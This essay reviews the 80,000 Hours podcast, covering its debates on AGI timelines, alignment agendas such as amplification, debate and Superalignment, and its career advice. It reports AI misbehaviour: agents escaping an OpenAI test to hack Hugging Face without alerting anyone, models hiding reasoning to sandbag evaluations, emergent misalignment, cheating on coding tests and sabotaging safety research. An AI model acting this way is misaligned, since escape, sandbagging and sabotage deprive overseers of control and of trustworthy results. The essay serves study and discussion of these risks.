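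Another commenter suggested inviting guests who doubt that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will lead to AGI. The best-known were the AI researchers François Chollet, Richard Sutton and Yann LeCun. Jeff Hawkins of the company Numenta and the academic Edan Meyer might be easier to get. The commenter argued that even a host who was 95% sure these people were wrong would benefit from working out why, and that nobody can persuade outsiders without knowing their objections.

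None of the five appeared in a numbered interview up to #259. The July 2026 archive of 80,000 Hours doesn't list them, and they weren't among the guests who followed. The show did address a related kind of scepticism in April 2026, when it released a ten-minute piece about a statistic behind the claim that "AI doesn't work". It said the statistic had misled millions.

### Disagreement among guests and hosts

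On its current podcast page, 80,000 Hours promises interviews with "researchers inside and outside the frontier companies", policymakers, activists, forecasters and sceptics. Whether the podcast includes sceptics depends on what a guest must doubt to count as one.

Many guests have questioned parts of the usual case for alarm. In 2020 Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, scrutinised the classic arguments for AI risk. Rohin Shah, who works on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, tried in 2023 to give both "doomers" and doubters a fair hearing, and returned in June 2026 to explain, among other things, where he disagrees with the doomers. Dean Ball argued in late 2025 that AI is a huge deal but that governments shouldn't regulate it yet.

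Toby Ord gave the fullest criticism of AGI timelines, which are estimates of when AGI will arrive. Ord is a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and wrote *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's future. In his interview with Wiblin, released on 6 August 2026, he set out 14 mistakes he often sees people make.

Several mistakes lead people to expect AGI too early. People treat a forecast of when AI *could* do something as a forecast of when it *will*. They treat AI research as if it were only programming, so they mistake progress in writing code for progress in research as a whole. They assume that the inputs to AI development will keep growing at the same rate, and that all of an AI system's abilities will arrive together. Others quote a single date and leave out the error bars. Ord recommends "broad timelines", which spread the probability over many years. He thinks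 transformative AI is likely about a decade away.

Ord is unsure about dates but still takes the danger seriously. Another mistake on his list is to treat "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. According to 80,000 Hours, he considers AI self-improvement uniquely dangerous in four ways, although he thinks it might not work at all. He also believes that a ban on superintelligence and a US-China treaty are both possible, and he would immediately ban AI systems from reasoning in ways that people can't monitor.

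Ord's argument for broad timelines bears on 80,000 Hours' plans. If AGI could arrive in three years or in twenty, an organisation has reason to prepare for both, perhaps by moving some people into jobs quickly while helping others build skills that take a decade. Planning only for an early deadline would neglect the second group. 80,000 Hours moved closer to Ord's view when it changed "by 2030" to "within the next decade".

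Tom Reed, the newest host, has challenged a different part of the case. Many people expect that once AI systems can do all the work of AI research, each generation will build a better successor and superintelligence will follow quickly. This is the idea of an intelligence explosion, driven by recursive self-improvement. Reed doesn't think it can happen inside a data centre, and in a 2026 monologue he explained why in five steps:

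1. Nobody gets good at most things without practice.
2. AI companies lack the data that their models would need to practise most things.
3. Learning more efficiently from data doesn't help, because in most cases the relevant data doesn't exist.
4. Simulations and artificially generated data can't fill the gap.
5. AI systems will therefore have to work throughout the economy before the data becomes available.

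Reed argued that without that experience, an isolated AI could only improve its test scores. It might appear to approach superintelligence without its gains carrying over to the outside world. He called this a "Goodhart Singularity", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

The fourth step is probably the weakest. AI has advanced rapidly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many of the answers, and nobody knows how many other fields people could turn into checkable exercises. Reed's conclusion also leaves room for serious harm, because a system that excelled only at coding could still be a very dangerous hacker. Still, he argued publicly against an idea that his fellow hosts treat as urgent, so the hosts don't all agree.

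Most of this disagreement is about how fast AI will improve, how it might go wrong and what governments should do. It is much harder to find guests who think the current technology is a dead end or that worrying about AI catastrophe is a distraction. The debate between Grace and Davidson stayed within the same range of views, and Wiblin once had similar trouble finding critics of markets. The show has guests who doubt early dates for advanced AI and guests who reject extreme pessimism, but it mostly lacks the outsiders listeners asked for.

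### After the Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, news broke that a large group of AI agents had escaped from a test at OpenAI. They hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and into OpenAI's own systems. According to 80,000 Hours, none of the agents tried to tell a human what was happening. Rodriguez soon released a video with a timeline of the events and excerpts from the agents' written reasoning. Wiblin followed with a monologue on 19 details from the incident and from OpenAI's report on its new model, Astra.

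In its update on the first half of 2026, 80,000 Hours said it had recently published a lot of content in response to the fast-changing public mood about the incident and threats to humanity's survival. One of these pieces became its most popular video monologue so far.

The growth came almost entirely from monologues. Between 3 March and 2 June 2026, the show released nine numbered interviews and four monologues. Between 7 August and early December, a slightly longer period, it released nine interviews and 12 monologues. These monologues covered Congress, Chinese access to American chips, scandals at AI companies and how a cyberattack might lead to human extinction, and some urged listeners to change jobs. Listeners had complained about repetitive conversations in late 2025, and a year later much of the show was one host responding to that month's events.

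The incident was one of several causes. Hutchinson had already planned more episodes and more of Wiblin's spoken essays in late 2025, and about 20 people joined 80,000 Hours in the first half of 2026. The American election and METR's report on how fast Anthropic's models were improving also came that autumn. The incident gave the larger team a reason to carry out its existing plans faster, and an audience that was paying attention.

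It also gave the hosts a concrete example of a danger that they had mostly described in the abstract. The example strengthens the claim that advanced AI carries grave risks, which is part of the basis for the 2025 strategy. It is less relevant to when AGI will arrive, and it is not evidence about whether a podcast on a broad range of topics would have prepared more people for the news.

Wiblin's tone changed quickly. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a monologue recorded before the incident and released on 4 August, he reviewed the year's evidence of faster progress and found it less decisive than it first appeared. Models still struggled with complex real-world tasks, such as running a café. After California's governor published a plan to regulate AI on 18 November, Wiblin recorded another monologue supporting it. According to 80,000 Hours, he warned in it that AI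 systems might do all the work of building their successors as soon as the following summer. A few months earlier, Ord had told him that transformative AI was probably a decade away.

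## How episodes present research agendas

Many of the researchers who discuss AI on the show have a research agenda, a set of linked questions that they want to answer and usually want others to work on too. They can explain the agenda in an interview, and the host can endorse it. Anyone can check the transcript for both. It is much harder to establish whether more people then work on the agenda, because the evidence would have to come from those people.

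The hosts did interviews like this years before the 2025 strategy, so there has been time to see how the early agendas turned out.

### Paul Christiano and weaker overseers

In October 2018 the show released episode 44, an interview with Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI. Christiano described AI alignment as the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want. Developers often train a system by scoring its actions and adjusting it to earn higher scores, which works as long as the scorer understands the actions. Christiano asked what would happen if an AI justified its design for a particle accelerator with physics that nobody could follow. People could approve the design and hope for the best, or they could reject whatever they didn't understand and lose much of what the AI could do for them.

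His answer was iterated amplification, which helps a weak overseer keep up with a stronger AI. A human starts by training an AI that is less capable than the human. When the AI becomes good enough to be useful, several copies of it help the human judge the next version, and so on. In symbols, with AI(*n*) for the *n*th version:

overseer(*n*) = human + several copies of AI(*n*)

AI(*n*+1) = AI(*n*), adjusted slightly to earn higher scores from overseer(*n*)

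Each copy on the team is slightly less capable than AI(*n*+1), but together they have to judge its actions better than it can choose them. Christiano compared this to 20 people supervising one person who is slightly smarter than they are. The team also has to make sure AI(*n*+1) behaves well in unusual situations, perhaps by inventing test cases that it can't tell from real ones. By the end of the process, the human does very little.

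Wiblin asked Christiano how a human and some weaker AIs could outsmart the AI they were training, then restated the answers in plainer words so Christiano could correct him. He also read an email from a listener who thought amplification was the most promising approach, mostly because nobody else had made a real proposal. Christiano responded with other people's objections. Some critics thought getting a team of AIs to work together safely was already the whole alignment problem. Some doubted anyone could guarantee good behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Others expected safety to be easy enough not to need such an elaborate scheme.

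They also discussed debate, a related proposal from Christiano and two colleagues. Two AIs argue about a question in front of a human judge, and each can attack any weak point in the other's case. Suppose a speaker always has ten possible points to make and the debate lasts six turns. The argument could go a million different ways, but the judge only has to follow one. If a critic who can choose any line of attack still loses, the other lines would probably have failed too.

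Wiblin suggested that a liar might have the advantage because there are many false claims to choose from and only one truth. Christiano replied that nobody would assign one AI to lie. Both would argue for whatever position they expected to win, so if lies won more often, both would lie. He didn't know whether debate favours the truth even when the judge is unbiased, and gave the example of someone who knows no calculus judging a dispute between two quantum physicists. Listeners therefore heard where the proposals might fail as well as how they were meant to work.

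Christiano also told listeners how they could contribute, including outside machine learning. He wanted computer scientists and philosophers to study when debates lead to the truth, and he saw a need for experiments on how people reason together. He sat on the board of Ought, a nonprofit that was testing whether a group could solve a hard problem in pieces when no member saw the whole. Ought was hiring researchers and engineers, and a machine learning background wasn't essential.

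In the episode notes, Wiblin called the interview with Christiano "the top resource I'm going to refer people to" on AI safety, and the show later re-aired it. Wiblin strongly endorsed Christiano as a guide to the problem, but he didn't predict that amplification, the approach Christiano proposed, would work.

In 2019 Christiano was still fairly optimistic about amplification, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. He thought some of its subproblems would matter even if a different approach turned out to be the answer. He later left OpenAI, and the Dwarkesh Podcast introduced him as head of the Alignment Research Center. He had also urged researchers to prepare for "prosaic AI", built by scaling up existing techniques without any new discovery about the nature of intelligence. That advice has held up well, since today's leading models were largely built that way. Amplification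 became one of several ideas for supervising AI whose work is hard to judge.

### OpenAI's plan to automate alignment research

Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, brought several of these ideas back to the show in 2023, when he was about to co-lead the company's new Superalignment project. OpenAI had promised the project 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, and wanted it to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

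In his 80,000 Hours interview, Leike began with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind ChatGPT. People compare responses and pick the one they prefer, and the developer trains the model to produce more like it. As the model's tasks get harder, people miss more of its mistakes. A model that should learn "don't write bugs" might learn "don't write bugs that humans find", and the two lessons look identical in training.

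Leike said the team wanted to make AI systems trustworthy enough to do alignment research, not to make them good at research, which he expected to happen anyway. He said he had no idea how to align an AI vastly smarter than humans, but he thought people could align the next generation of models. Those models could then help align their successors, and so on.

Leike already had some evidence that AI could help people supervise AI. In a randomised trial, OpenAI asked people to find problems in summaries and gave some participants critiques written by a model. The critiques helped people find 50% more flaws. To test whether a model had information it wasn't reporting, Leike proposed having it classify code as buggy or sound and also describe the bugs. If it marks code as buggy but doesn't point to the bug, it has information that its supervisors aren't getting.

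Another experiment used a weak model to label data, then trained a stronger model on those labels to see how much of its ability it kept despite the poor labels. Leike saw this as a small-scale version of humans training AI that is smarter than they are. He also wanted to try several other ideas, including debate and breaking tasks into pieces, and measure which worked best.

Wiblin put listeners' doubts to Leike. One listener asked whether OpenAI was raising its spending on more capable AI even faster than its spending on alignment. Leike said the right comparison was with earlier spending on alignment, and Wiblin moved on without getting an answer. Wiblin did better with the objection that a model might understand perfectly what people want without caring about it. Leike agreed that this was central to the main worries about alignment and said his team was trying to solve it.

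Wiblin was more enthusiastic about this project than about most. He told listeners it could be "one of the most important things that happens on Earth this decade", adding that his colleagues might disagree. Leike used the interview to recruit, and mentioned that the team working on weak labels needed a manager.

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year later, after both of its leaders had left. Leike moved to Anthropic. The interview's explanation of the problem is still useful, but Wiblin was partly endorsing one company's commitment, which didn't last. The research continued elsewhere, and in 2025 Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, recommended automating alignment research, among other projects.

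### Measuring AI and looking inside it

Beth Barnes, who heads METR, came on the show in 2025 to discuss a measurement. METR times human experts on a range of tasks, then finds the length of task that an AI completes half the time. According to *Beth Barnes on the most important graph in AI right now*, that length was about an hour in mid-2025, up from 30 minutes seven months before and 15 minutes seven months before that. If the trend continued, then after *m* more months:

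task length = 1 hour × 2^(*m*/7)

That gives about six hours for December 2026. Progress has been faster than that. By then, the leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The METR report that Rodriguez covered in November 2026 estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

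Task length is easier to understand than most test scores but also easy to misread. A model with a one-hour task length still fails half of the one-hour tasks, and it may not be able to do an hour of work in every job. In episode 47 (2026) of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, METR's David Rein and the host, Daniel Filan, discussed the measure in more technical detail, including how realistic the tasks were and whether some of the progress came from spending more money to run the models.

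Barnes saw many weaknesses in AI testing, including hidden reasoning, which she described for 80,000 Hours. A model that must answer at once has little chance to consider whether it is being tested. If it can first write thousands of words of reasoning that the tester never sees, it might decide to look less capable than it is. The episode's title was a strong endorsement of the graph, but Barnes was more careful about the testing behind such results.

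Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, might eventually help with hidden reasoning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind discussed it on the show in 2025, and Leike had explained the opportunity in 2023. Researchers can record and alter every part of a neural network exactly, as if they had a perfect brain scanner, but they don't understand how the network works. Leike's team had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of about 300,000 neurons, the basic units of a network, in the much smaller GPT-2. The team then scored each explanation by how well it predicted when the neuron would activate. One neuron responded to things related to Canada, but on average the explanations weren't very good.

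Wiblin said he couldn't see how thousands of facts like the Canada neuron would add up to knowledge of a model's goals. Leike didn't claim they would, but he thought interpretability might work best as a final check, in which researchers look for signs of deception in a model they have already tried to align. They would have to keep the check separate from training, because training a model to pass it would probably make the check useless.

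Owain Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI, discussed a surprising result on the show in 2026. Evans (2025) had told an audience in *Emergent Misalignment* that after his team further trained models on examples of insecure code, the models expressed extreme views on unrelated subjects, including sympathy for Nazism. His tentative explanation was that the training rewarded malicious behaviour in one area while nothing kept the models well behaved elsewhere.

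In the interview for 80,000 Hours, Evans described evidence that models sometimes take on a whole character. Before misbehaving, one model wrote about needing to adopt a "bad boy persona". Anthropic trained another model in which cheating on coding tasks led to wider misbehaviour, and it tried to sabotage safety research when staff used it to help. According to Qureshi (2026), who hosted the interview, the training data in one of Evans's examples would have passed even a very thorough safety audit. This is a serious problem for developers who rely on screening data for harmful content. Evans and Qureshi also discussed the more hopeful possibility that good behaviour spreads in the same way.

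### Agreements and legal rights

Some of the research agendas discussed on the show in 2026 had more to do with treaties and law than with training models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, discussed a negotiated slowdown in AI development. Tom Milton discussed how to verify what AI chips are doing. The two topics are related because a government that agreed to limit AI training would want a way to check that its rivals weren't secretly breaking the agreement.

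The philosopher Simon Goldstein talked about legal rights for AI, the subject of a paper he wrote with the law professor Peter Salib, who explained it on AXRP. They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people, because this would make the systems less likely to attack humanity. An AI that can get what it wants through trade, and trust a court to enforce the deal, has less reason to take it by force. Because the argument is about human safety, it doesn't depend on AI systems being conscious. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, questioned whether such rights might lead to war between humans and AI instead, and whether trade would still be worthwhile for an AI that was better than people at nearly everything.

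### Karnofsky's 39 projects

Holden Karnofsky's interview contains the fullest list of tasks among these episodes. He and Wiblin recorded it in July 2025, and the show released it that October as episode #226.

Karnofsky began by saying that in about 2016, people who worried about AI could theorise about alignment, raise awareness or try to recruit more people like themselves, but they rarely found out whether any of it was working. His own blog series on why this might be the most important century ended with a "call to vigilance", because he had no actions to recommend. In an earlier interview for 80,000 Hours, he had favoured safety standards, which he hoped would help against many risks.

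By 2025 models had become capable enough to misbehave in ways that researchers could study. Karnofsky could therefore recommend "well-scoped object-level work", meaning a job with a defined goal and a boss, in which people find out whether they have succeeded. He warned that his examples were only those he happened to know about and might not be the best.

80,000 Hours counted 39 projects, though the total depends on how finely one divides them. They fall into roughly these groups:

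| Type of work | Examples from the interview |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Stop models from cheating on tasks; try out fixes on models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave |
| Building test cases | Train models to hide flaws in code, communicate secretly or serve a hidden master, then learn to catch them |
| Capability tests | Find out whether a model can pretend to be less capable than it is |
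| Useful skills | Train AI to do alignment research, make forecasts, advise on decisions and repair software |
| Safeguards and security | Block help with biological weapons; protect research from sabotage by AI systems or staff |
| Rules for behaviour | Decide when a model should obey the user, the company deploying it or neither |
| Public information | Track and forecast AI abilities; detect serious incidents without invading customers' privacy |
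| Welfare and dealings with AI | Study models' preferences; let them leave conversations; decide when people may lie to them |
| Human relationships with AI | Count how many people feel close to an AI, and discourage unhealthy attachments |
| Preparing for pandemics | Develop and stockpile masks and other protective equipment |

Karnofsky explained one alignment project in enough detail to show how such work is done. Suppose developers ask a model to write a program, and it writes one that stores the answers to the tests instead of solving the problem. If the developers reward the result, they may teach the model to cheat against their wishes. They could instead tell it during training that cheating is fine, so that it is following instructions when it cheats. Once the model is in use, they would tell it not to cheat. Karnofsky said this apparently works to some extent. He warned that a model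 that seems to cheat less may have become better at hiding it, but he thought current models were unreliable enough that researchers could check.

Wiblin mostly encouraged Karnofsky to keep going, but when Karnofsky called work on AI welfare very tractable, Wiblin asked how anyone could know what a model was experiencing. Karnofsky replied that researchers could get better at testing what models report about themselves, and that companies could meanwhile offer easy options, such as letting a model end a conversation. Wiblin pointed out that training can make a model report any experience at all, so developers would need to avoid steering its answers. Karnofsky said people disagreed about that, since some think that training a model to have a good time really would give it one.

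The exchange also exposed a problem with the promise that people will know whether they have succeeded. A company can easily tell whether its exit button works, but not whether the button makes a model better off. Which rules a model should follow is partly a moral question, so no experiment will settle it. The promise is most convincing for software security and for catching models that researchers have trained to misbehave, where the researchers know what they hid.

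Wiblin said that much of the problem might just be engineering. Karnofsky said more cautiously that the solutions to at least some engineering problems "buy us some amount of risk reduction". He wanted many modest improvements that were cheap enough for other companies to copy. His model was the campaign for farm animals, in which advocates persuaded food companies to promise cage-free eggs while laws remained hard to change. He still believed that getting risk really low would require government policy. On this view, the projects would give lawmakers better measures to choose from.

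A list of projects may not deal with the main obstacle. In an interview recorded in December 2025, which Wiblin summarised for the EA Forum, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind said the bigger challenge was carrying out safety work under the competing pressures of a frontier AI company. Having more good ideas wouldn't solve that. Karnofsky's emphasis on cheap measures is a partial answer, but it helps little when a necessary measure is expensive.

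He had also changed his mind about an agenda of his own. With METR, he had worked on responsible scaling policies, in which a company says what safeguards it will need as its models become more dangerous. He told Wiblin that these policies had pushed companies to take precautions and had given lawmakers wording they could use. But he wanted companies to drop promises that effectively required them to pause alone, and Anthropic dropped its own in February 2026.

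How worthwhile a project looks also depends on which dangers seem most serious. Karnofsky was more worried about AI doing AI research than about cyberattacks. He argued that hackers had done little lasting damage to power and water systems, that operators can often restart these systems by hand within hours, and that people could adopt better defences if attacks grew worse. A listener would get rather different advice about where to work from this interview than from the show's 2026 monologue on cyberattacks and human extinction.

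80,000 Hours endorsed the list more openly than it had endorsed Christiano's proposals. Wiblin called it "very inspiring", and in his forum post about the interview he quoted Karnofsky's view that whatever people's skills are, there is probably a way to use them. Karnofsky said of alignment research that "we should just shovel people into it". But he didn't rank the projects, and he thought that beyond a certain point people should choose by what suits them, because estimates of impact are so uncertain.

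### Whether the interviews spread the research

The transcripts are good evidence that the hosts and guests explained these agendas, and often that they endorsed them. The transcripts can't show that anyone took up the work as a result.

Several of the agendas were already spreading by other routes. Evans's paper on insecure code came out in February 2025. When he appeared on AXRP (2025) that June, he was already discussing other researchers' reactions and the follow-up work. Qureshi interviewed him a year later, so her interview can't have prompted the early follow-up work, though it may have brought the idea to people outside the field.

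Leike and Christiano had already written a paper together on learning from human feedback when Christiano explained debate and breaking tasks into pieces on the show in 2018. Leike's 2023 plan included both techniques, but he had much more direct ways to learn about Christiano's ideas than a podcast, so the overlap doesn't show that the episode influenced him.

Leike had also explained the Superalignment plan on episode 24 of AXRP (2023), days before his interview with Wiblin came out. Wiblin said on air that the AXRP interview suited people already in AI safety, so he would concentrate on questions from people outside it. If the 80,000 Hours interview led to more research, it probably did so mainly by bringing in newcomers rather than by changing what established researchers worked on.

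An influential interview might leave few citations in academic papers, because researchers cite the work they build on and seldom the conversation that first interested them in a subject. Employers could learn more by asking applicants. Ought, for example, could have asked applicants in late 2018 how they had heard of it, and compared the number of good applications in the weeks before and after Christiano's interview. A jump would be fair evidence that the interview had helped, although some of those applicants might have found Ought anyway.

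Karnofsky's list may be the easiest to follow up because its projects are specific. Someone could count the people studying hidden loyalties in AI models before October 2025 and again a year later, then ask the newcomers why they started. The count alone wouldn't show whether the list drew them in, since AI companies were also hiring quickly and researchers had more to study in the models themselves.

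## Career advice given on the show

The show has offered career advice since the month after the Christiano interview, when it released an episode about how two people had joined a research agenda they found convincing. The early advice mostly explained how to get a particular kind of job. By late 2026, the hosts were asking listeners to change jobs within months.

### Six weeks instead of a PhD

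Episode 47 featured two engineers who had stopped working on their PhDs. Catherine Olsson had left computational neuroscience after three years and was working at Google Brain, an AI research group. Daniel Ziegler had taken leave from a machine learning PhD at Stanford after two weeks and joined OpenAI's safety team. Wiblin and Harris (2018) told listeners in *PhD or programming?* that Ziegler had spent six weeks preparing for OpenAI's interview, while the PhD might have taken six years.

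Ziegler and a housemate worked from a list of about 50 papers on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Olsson described their routine in a companion guide, 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018). They read 20 to 30 of the papers, at about two hours each, but spent most of their time programming. They picked a handful of algorithms, rebuilt each one from its paper, got it working on an easy problem and then tried harder ones, such as the Atari game Breakout. Each algorithm took two to ten days. Ziegler later wished he had spent a little more time on the mathematics, but he had practised turning papers into working code, which was the skill OpenAI needed.

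Olsson estimated that people who already know the basics of machine learning need at least 200 hours of this kind of practice. She also said applicants should have a technical degree or comparable experience, be able to pass a software engineering interview at Google, and usually be willing to move to London or the San Francisco Bay Area. Some jobs required no machine learning. OpenAI's safety team, for instance, wanted a software engineer to build tools such as a website for collecting human feedback.

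Olsson advised people to "just dive in" and look for the smallest step that would bring them closer to the work. But she also objected to treating "AI safety" as a single field. Proving theorems about decision-making and stopping image classifiers from making silly mistakes are different jobs, so she wanted people to decide which problem they cared about before they chose what to learn. Engineers could start straight away on some problems that already had agreed methods, but nobody yet knew how to start on others.

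The episode is unusually practical, and a programmer could have started following its advice the same evening. It is less useful as evidence that the route works for most people who try it, although Ziegler and Olsson both expected that others could copy them. Ziegler had a computer science degree from MIT and a place at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, who then led OpenAI's safety team, had told him what to study. Olsson got her first job at OpenAI after writing to Greg Brockman, one of its founders, whom she knew slightly from MIT.

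In February 2022, 80,000 Hours added a note to the guide saying that the need for software engineers seemed even greater, and that newcomers needed less knowledge of AI safety than the guide implied. The guide also links to a warning that working at a leading AI lab might cause harm.

### Todd's three timelines

Benjamin Todd gave much broader advice in an interview with Qureshi recorded on 7 May 2026, shortly before Todd's new careers book came out. He had been talking to forecasters and AI researchers in the Bay Area. Some of the forecasters with the best records saw around a 10% chance that AI would begin automating AI research that year. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had published an estimate of 60% by the end of 2028. Todd thought that once this happened, each AI company could run the equivalent of about ten million researchers and might make five years of progress in one.

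He nevertheless told listeners that they don't all need to plan for the shortest timeline. He described three, which differ in when AI can outperform people at most tasks. In the fastest, AGI arrives by 2029, so someone planning for it has to rely mostly on the skills and contacts they already have. The middle timeline favours skills that take a few years to learn. In the slowest, progress reaches a plateau that lasts for decades, which would leave time for a doctorate or a decade in government.

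Which timeline to plan for also depends on career stage. Todd contrasted a fresh graduate with a senior government official, who has far more influence now. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose five years of training would make the graduate four times as useful, while the official would become only 10% more useful over the same period. Waiting is then better for the graduate if the chance that the work will still matter in five years is above 25%, but better for the official only if that chance is above 91%. This calculation ignores any good either of them does in the meantime, but it shows why two people with the same forecast might reasonably make opposite choices.

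Todd argued that AI safety needs more than technical researchers. He considered loss of control among the most important and neglected risks, but he compared the coming changes to an Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, which would bring many other problems. Preventing a small group from seizing power requires people who understand politics and institutions. Protection against engineered pandemics mainly requires engineers and people who can build companies. When 80,000 Hours surveyed organisations about their hiring bottlenecks, many named operations, which covers management, recruitment, accounting and finding an office. Communications and government were also short of people. Todd thought someone with no AI background could get into these kinds of roles in a couple of months.

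He recommended that people who keep their current jobs donate, spread accurate ideas about AI and build political support for a pause. His example for donors was METR, which had about 30 promising projects but enough staff for only one or two a quarter. At that rate the list would take four to eight years to finish. A donation would speed it up only if METR could find good people to hire, so the example supports changing careers at least as well as donating.

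Qureshi also asked whether AI would take the jobs Todd was recommending. He replied that partial automation often raises wages and employment at first. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time analysing images, so if AI halved that part of the work, each radiologist would get through about 20% more:

output = 1 ÷ (1 − 1/6) = 1.2 times as much

A hospital might then hire more radiologists, not fewer. Cash machines had a similar effect on bank tellers for 20 years, until people began to bank on their phones. Todd therefore suggested moving towards whatever is most valuable at the time, especially social skills, management and messy work that requires judgement. He advised a student who could become a consultant against retraining as a plumber, because consultants still earn much more than plumbers, and the gap might take many years to close.

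He discussed the same subjects that month on The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *Your Biggest Lever*. The episode's notes also cover the pros and cons of working at frontier companies, and when to start an organisation instead of joining one.

### Three months to a new career

For the practical steps, Todd referred listeners to a guide by Matt Beard, an adviser at 80,000 Hours who has spoken with hundreds of people trying to enter the field. In *How to get into AI safety in three months*, published by 80,000 Hours, Beard tells them to:

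1. Read or listen to a couple of dozen hours of basic material, until they could hold a half-hour conversation about the main problems and some possible solutions.
2. Find out which skills employers want, and test their own with small projects that take a weekend or a few evenings.
3. Apply for fellowships and jobs, including some that seem out of reach and some outside AI safety that would build useful skills.
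4. Talk to people in the field, ideally in a hub such as San Francisco, London or Washington.
5. Practise deliberately and build up a portfolio if the applications fail.
6. Publish their work early so that other people can criticise it and employers can see it.

Beard suggests reading for about half an hour a day. At that pace, 24 hours of material takes 48 days, more than half of the three months, and Olsson's 200 hours of programming practice would take over a year. The timetable therefore suits people whose existing skills transfer almost directly, such as an accountant seeking an accounting job elsewhere. Beard himself limits the claim to efficient, driven people and says that those without relevant experience may first need to work elsewhere for a year.

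He reports that almost everyone he advised who found work in AI safety had followed these steps. That would be stronger evidence if he also said how many people followed them and didn't find work in the field. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a forum post, puts the field at between 1,100 and a few thousand people and describes it as very short of talent, but also mentions "countless stories" of mid-career professionals trying to get in. Both can be true if employers lack particular people, such as experienced managers, but have plenty of other applicants.

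### Whether to join a frontier AI company

The 2018 episode presented OpenAI and Google as good places to do safety work, and the show has often discussed working at AI companies since. In September 2025, for example, 80,000 Hours billed the second half of its Neel Nanda interview as advice for people who want to work at one. The advice to work at these companies is probably the most disputed the show gives, because they are also building the technology that its hosts fear.

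Karnofsky made the fullest case for joining a frontier AI company. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he described three ways to reduce risk that only such a company can use. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy. It can attract talented staff by behaving responsibly, which pressures less careful companies to improve. It can also tell the world what the most powerful models can do, because it has them.

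Critics reply that a company has to race to stay at the frontier, which makes its competitors race harder. Wiblin described this to Karnofsky as a prisoner's dilemma in which every company would prefer that they all slow down, but each gains by racing whatever the others do. So they all race and end up worse off. Karnofsky accepted that if this were true, joining the race would be wrong in the way that littering is wrong.

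But he thought it "explains almost nothing" about AI, because many of the people building it don't want to slow down. Some don't believe in the risks, and he suspected that others would accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of owning the most successful business in history. If Anthropic withdrew, he expected them to celebrate and hire the people who still wanted to win.

Wiblin asked whether the others would slow down even a little. Karnofsky conceded that progress would slow, mainly because fewer people would be working on it, but he expected only a slight slowdown even if everyone who shared his worries left the industry. He would welcome a slowdown in itself, but thought the loss of safety work would outweigh the benefit. Karnofsky's wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president, so he has a large financial stake in the answer.

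Nobody has measured how much working at an AI company speeds up AI development or how much it helps safety, and the balance must differ from job to job. A researcher who makes models more capable certainly speeds up development, and helps safety only indirectly, by keeping a relatively careful company competitive. A researcher who studies deception in models helps safety more directly, and speeds up development mostly indirectly. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, made a similar distinction in an interview that the hosts excerpted for 80,000 Hours' *AGI disagreements and misconceptions*. He opposed working at AI companies except in some safety roles.

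The show has also aired a different view of the race from Karnofsky's. In October 2026 Rodriguez released a monologue arguing that Silicon Valley can't slow down on its own. According to 80,000 Hours, she said that the people building AI also think it is moving too fast, but competitive pressure keeps them going, which is very close to the prisoner's dilemma Karnofsky had rejected. Both think low risk requires government rules, but they disagree about how many of the people racing would welcome them.

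In episode 254, Max Nadeau argued for working outside the frontier companies and discussed with Qureshi why nonprofits can do more for safety. Nadeau helps Coefficient Giving, the show's largest funder, choose technical safety projects to support. One of the gaps he most wanted to fill was independent assessment of the companies' safety claims, which a company can't provide for itself, however honest its staff are. Karnofsky had acknowledged that outside groups have their own advantages and can be just as useful, so the two differ mainly in emphasis.

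The argument became more heated in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In a post reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". The post had 159 million views, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). In November, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argued that effective altruism had become too close to AI companies and that humanists should take the lead. Advice to take jobs at those companies would tend to bring the two closer.

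That autumn, Wiblin himself asked everyone who works at an AI company to reconsider whether their current role was their best opportunity to help, and to move if it wasn't. Moving to another role at the same company could be enough if the new role either delayed recursive self-improvement or made it less likely to end badly.

80,000 Hours lists eight changes that Wiblin thought should prompt this, though he called all of them debatable. Companies catch much misbehaviour by reading the reasoning that models write down, and he expected this to stop working without a big push to preserve it. He thought safety researchers were wasting effort if they patched visible symptoms and left deeper faults alone, and that their tests needed to become much more credible to stop misleading the public. He also thought that helping to make models more capable was worse than before, particularly if it brought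 self-improvement forward, and that purely commercial work needed less and less help.

The other changes were about what staff could do instead. They could work on slowing the frontier, which Wiblin considered "unambiguously necessary", or take one of the new opportunities outside the companies. They could also organise with their colleagues, though he thought time for this was running out, since a company whose models do most of the research has less reason to worry about its researchers leaving.

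Much of this is compatible with what Karnofsky said a year earlier, since a safety researcher at Anthropic could follow both and stay. The advice differs most for people in Coxon's old job. Karnofsky sees value in keeping a careful company in the race, which gives them some reason to stay, while Wiblin's argument gives them a strong reason to find other work.

### Founding organisations and checking the companies

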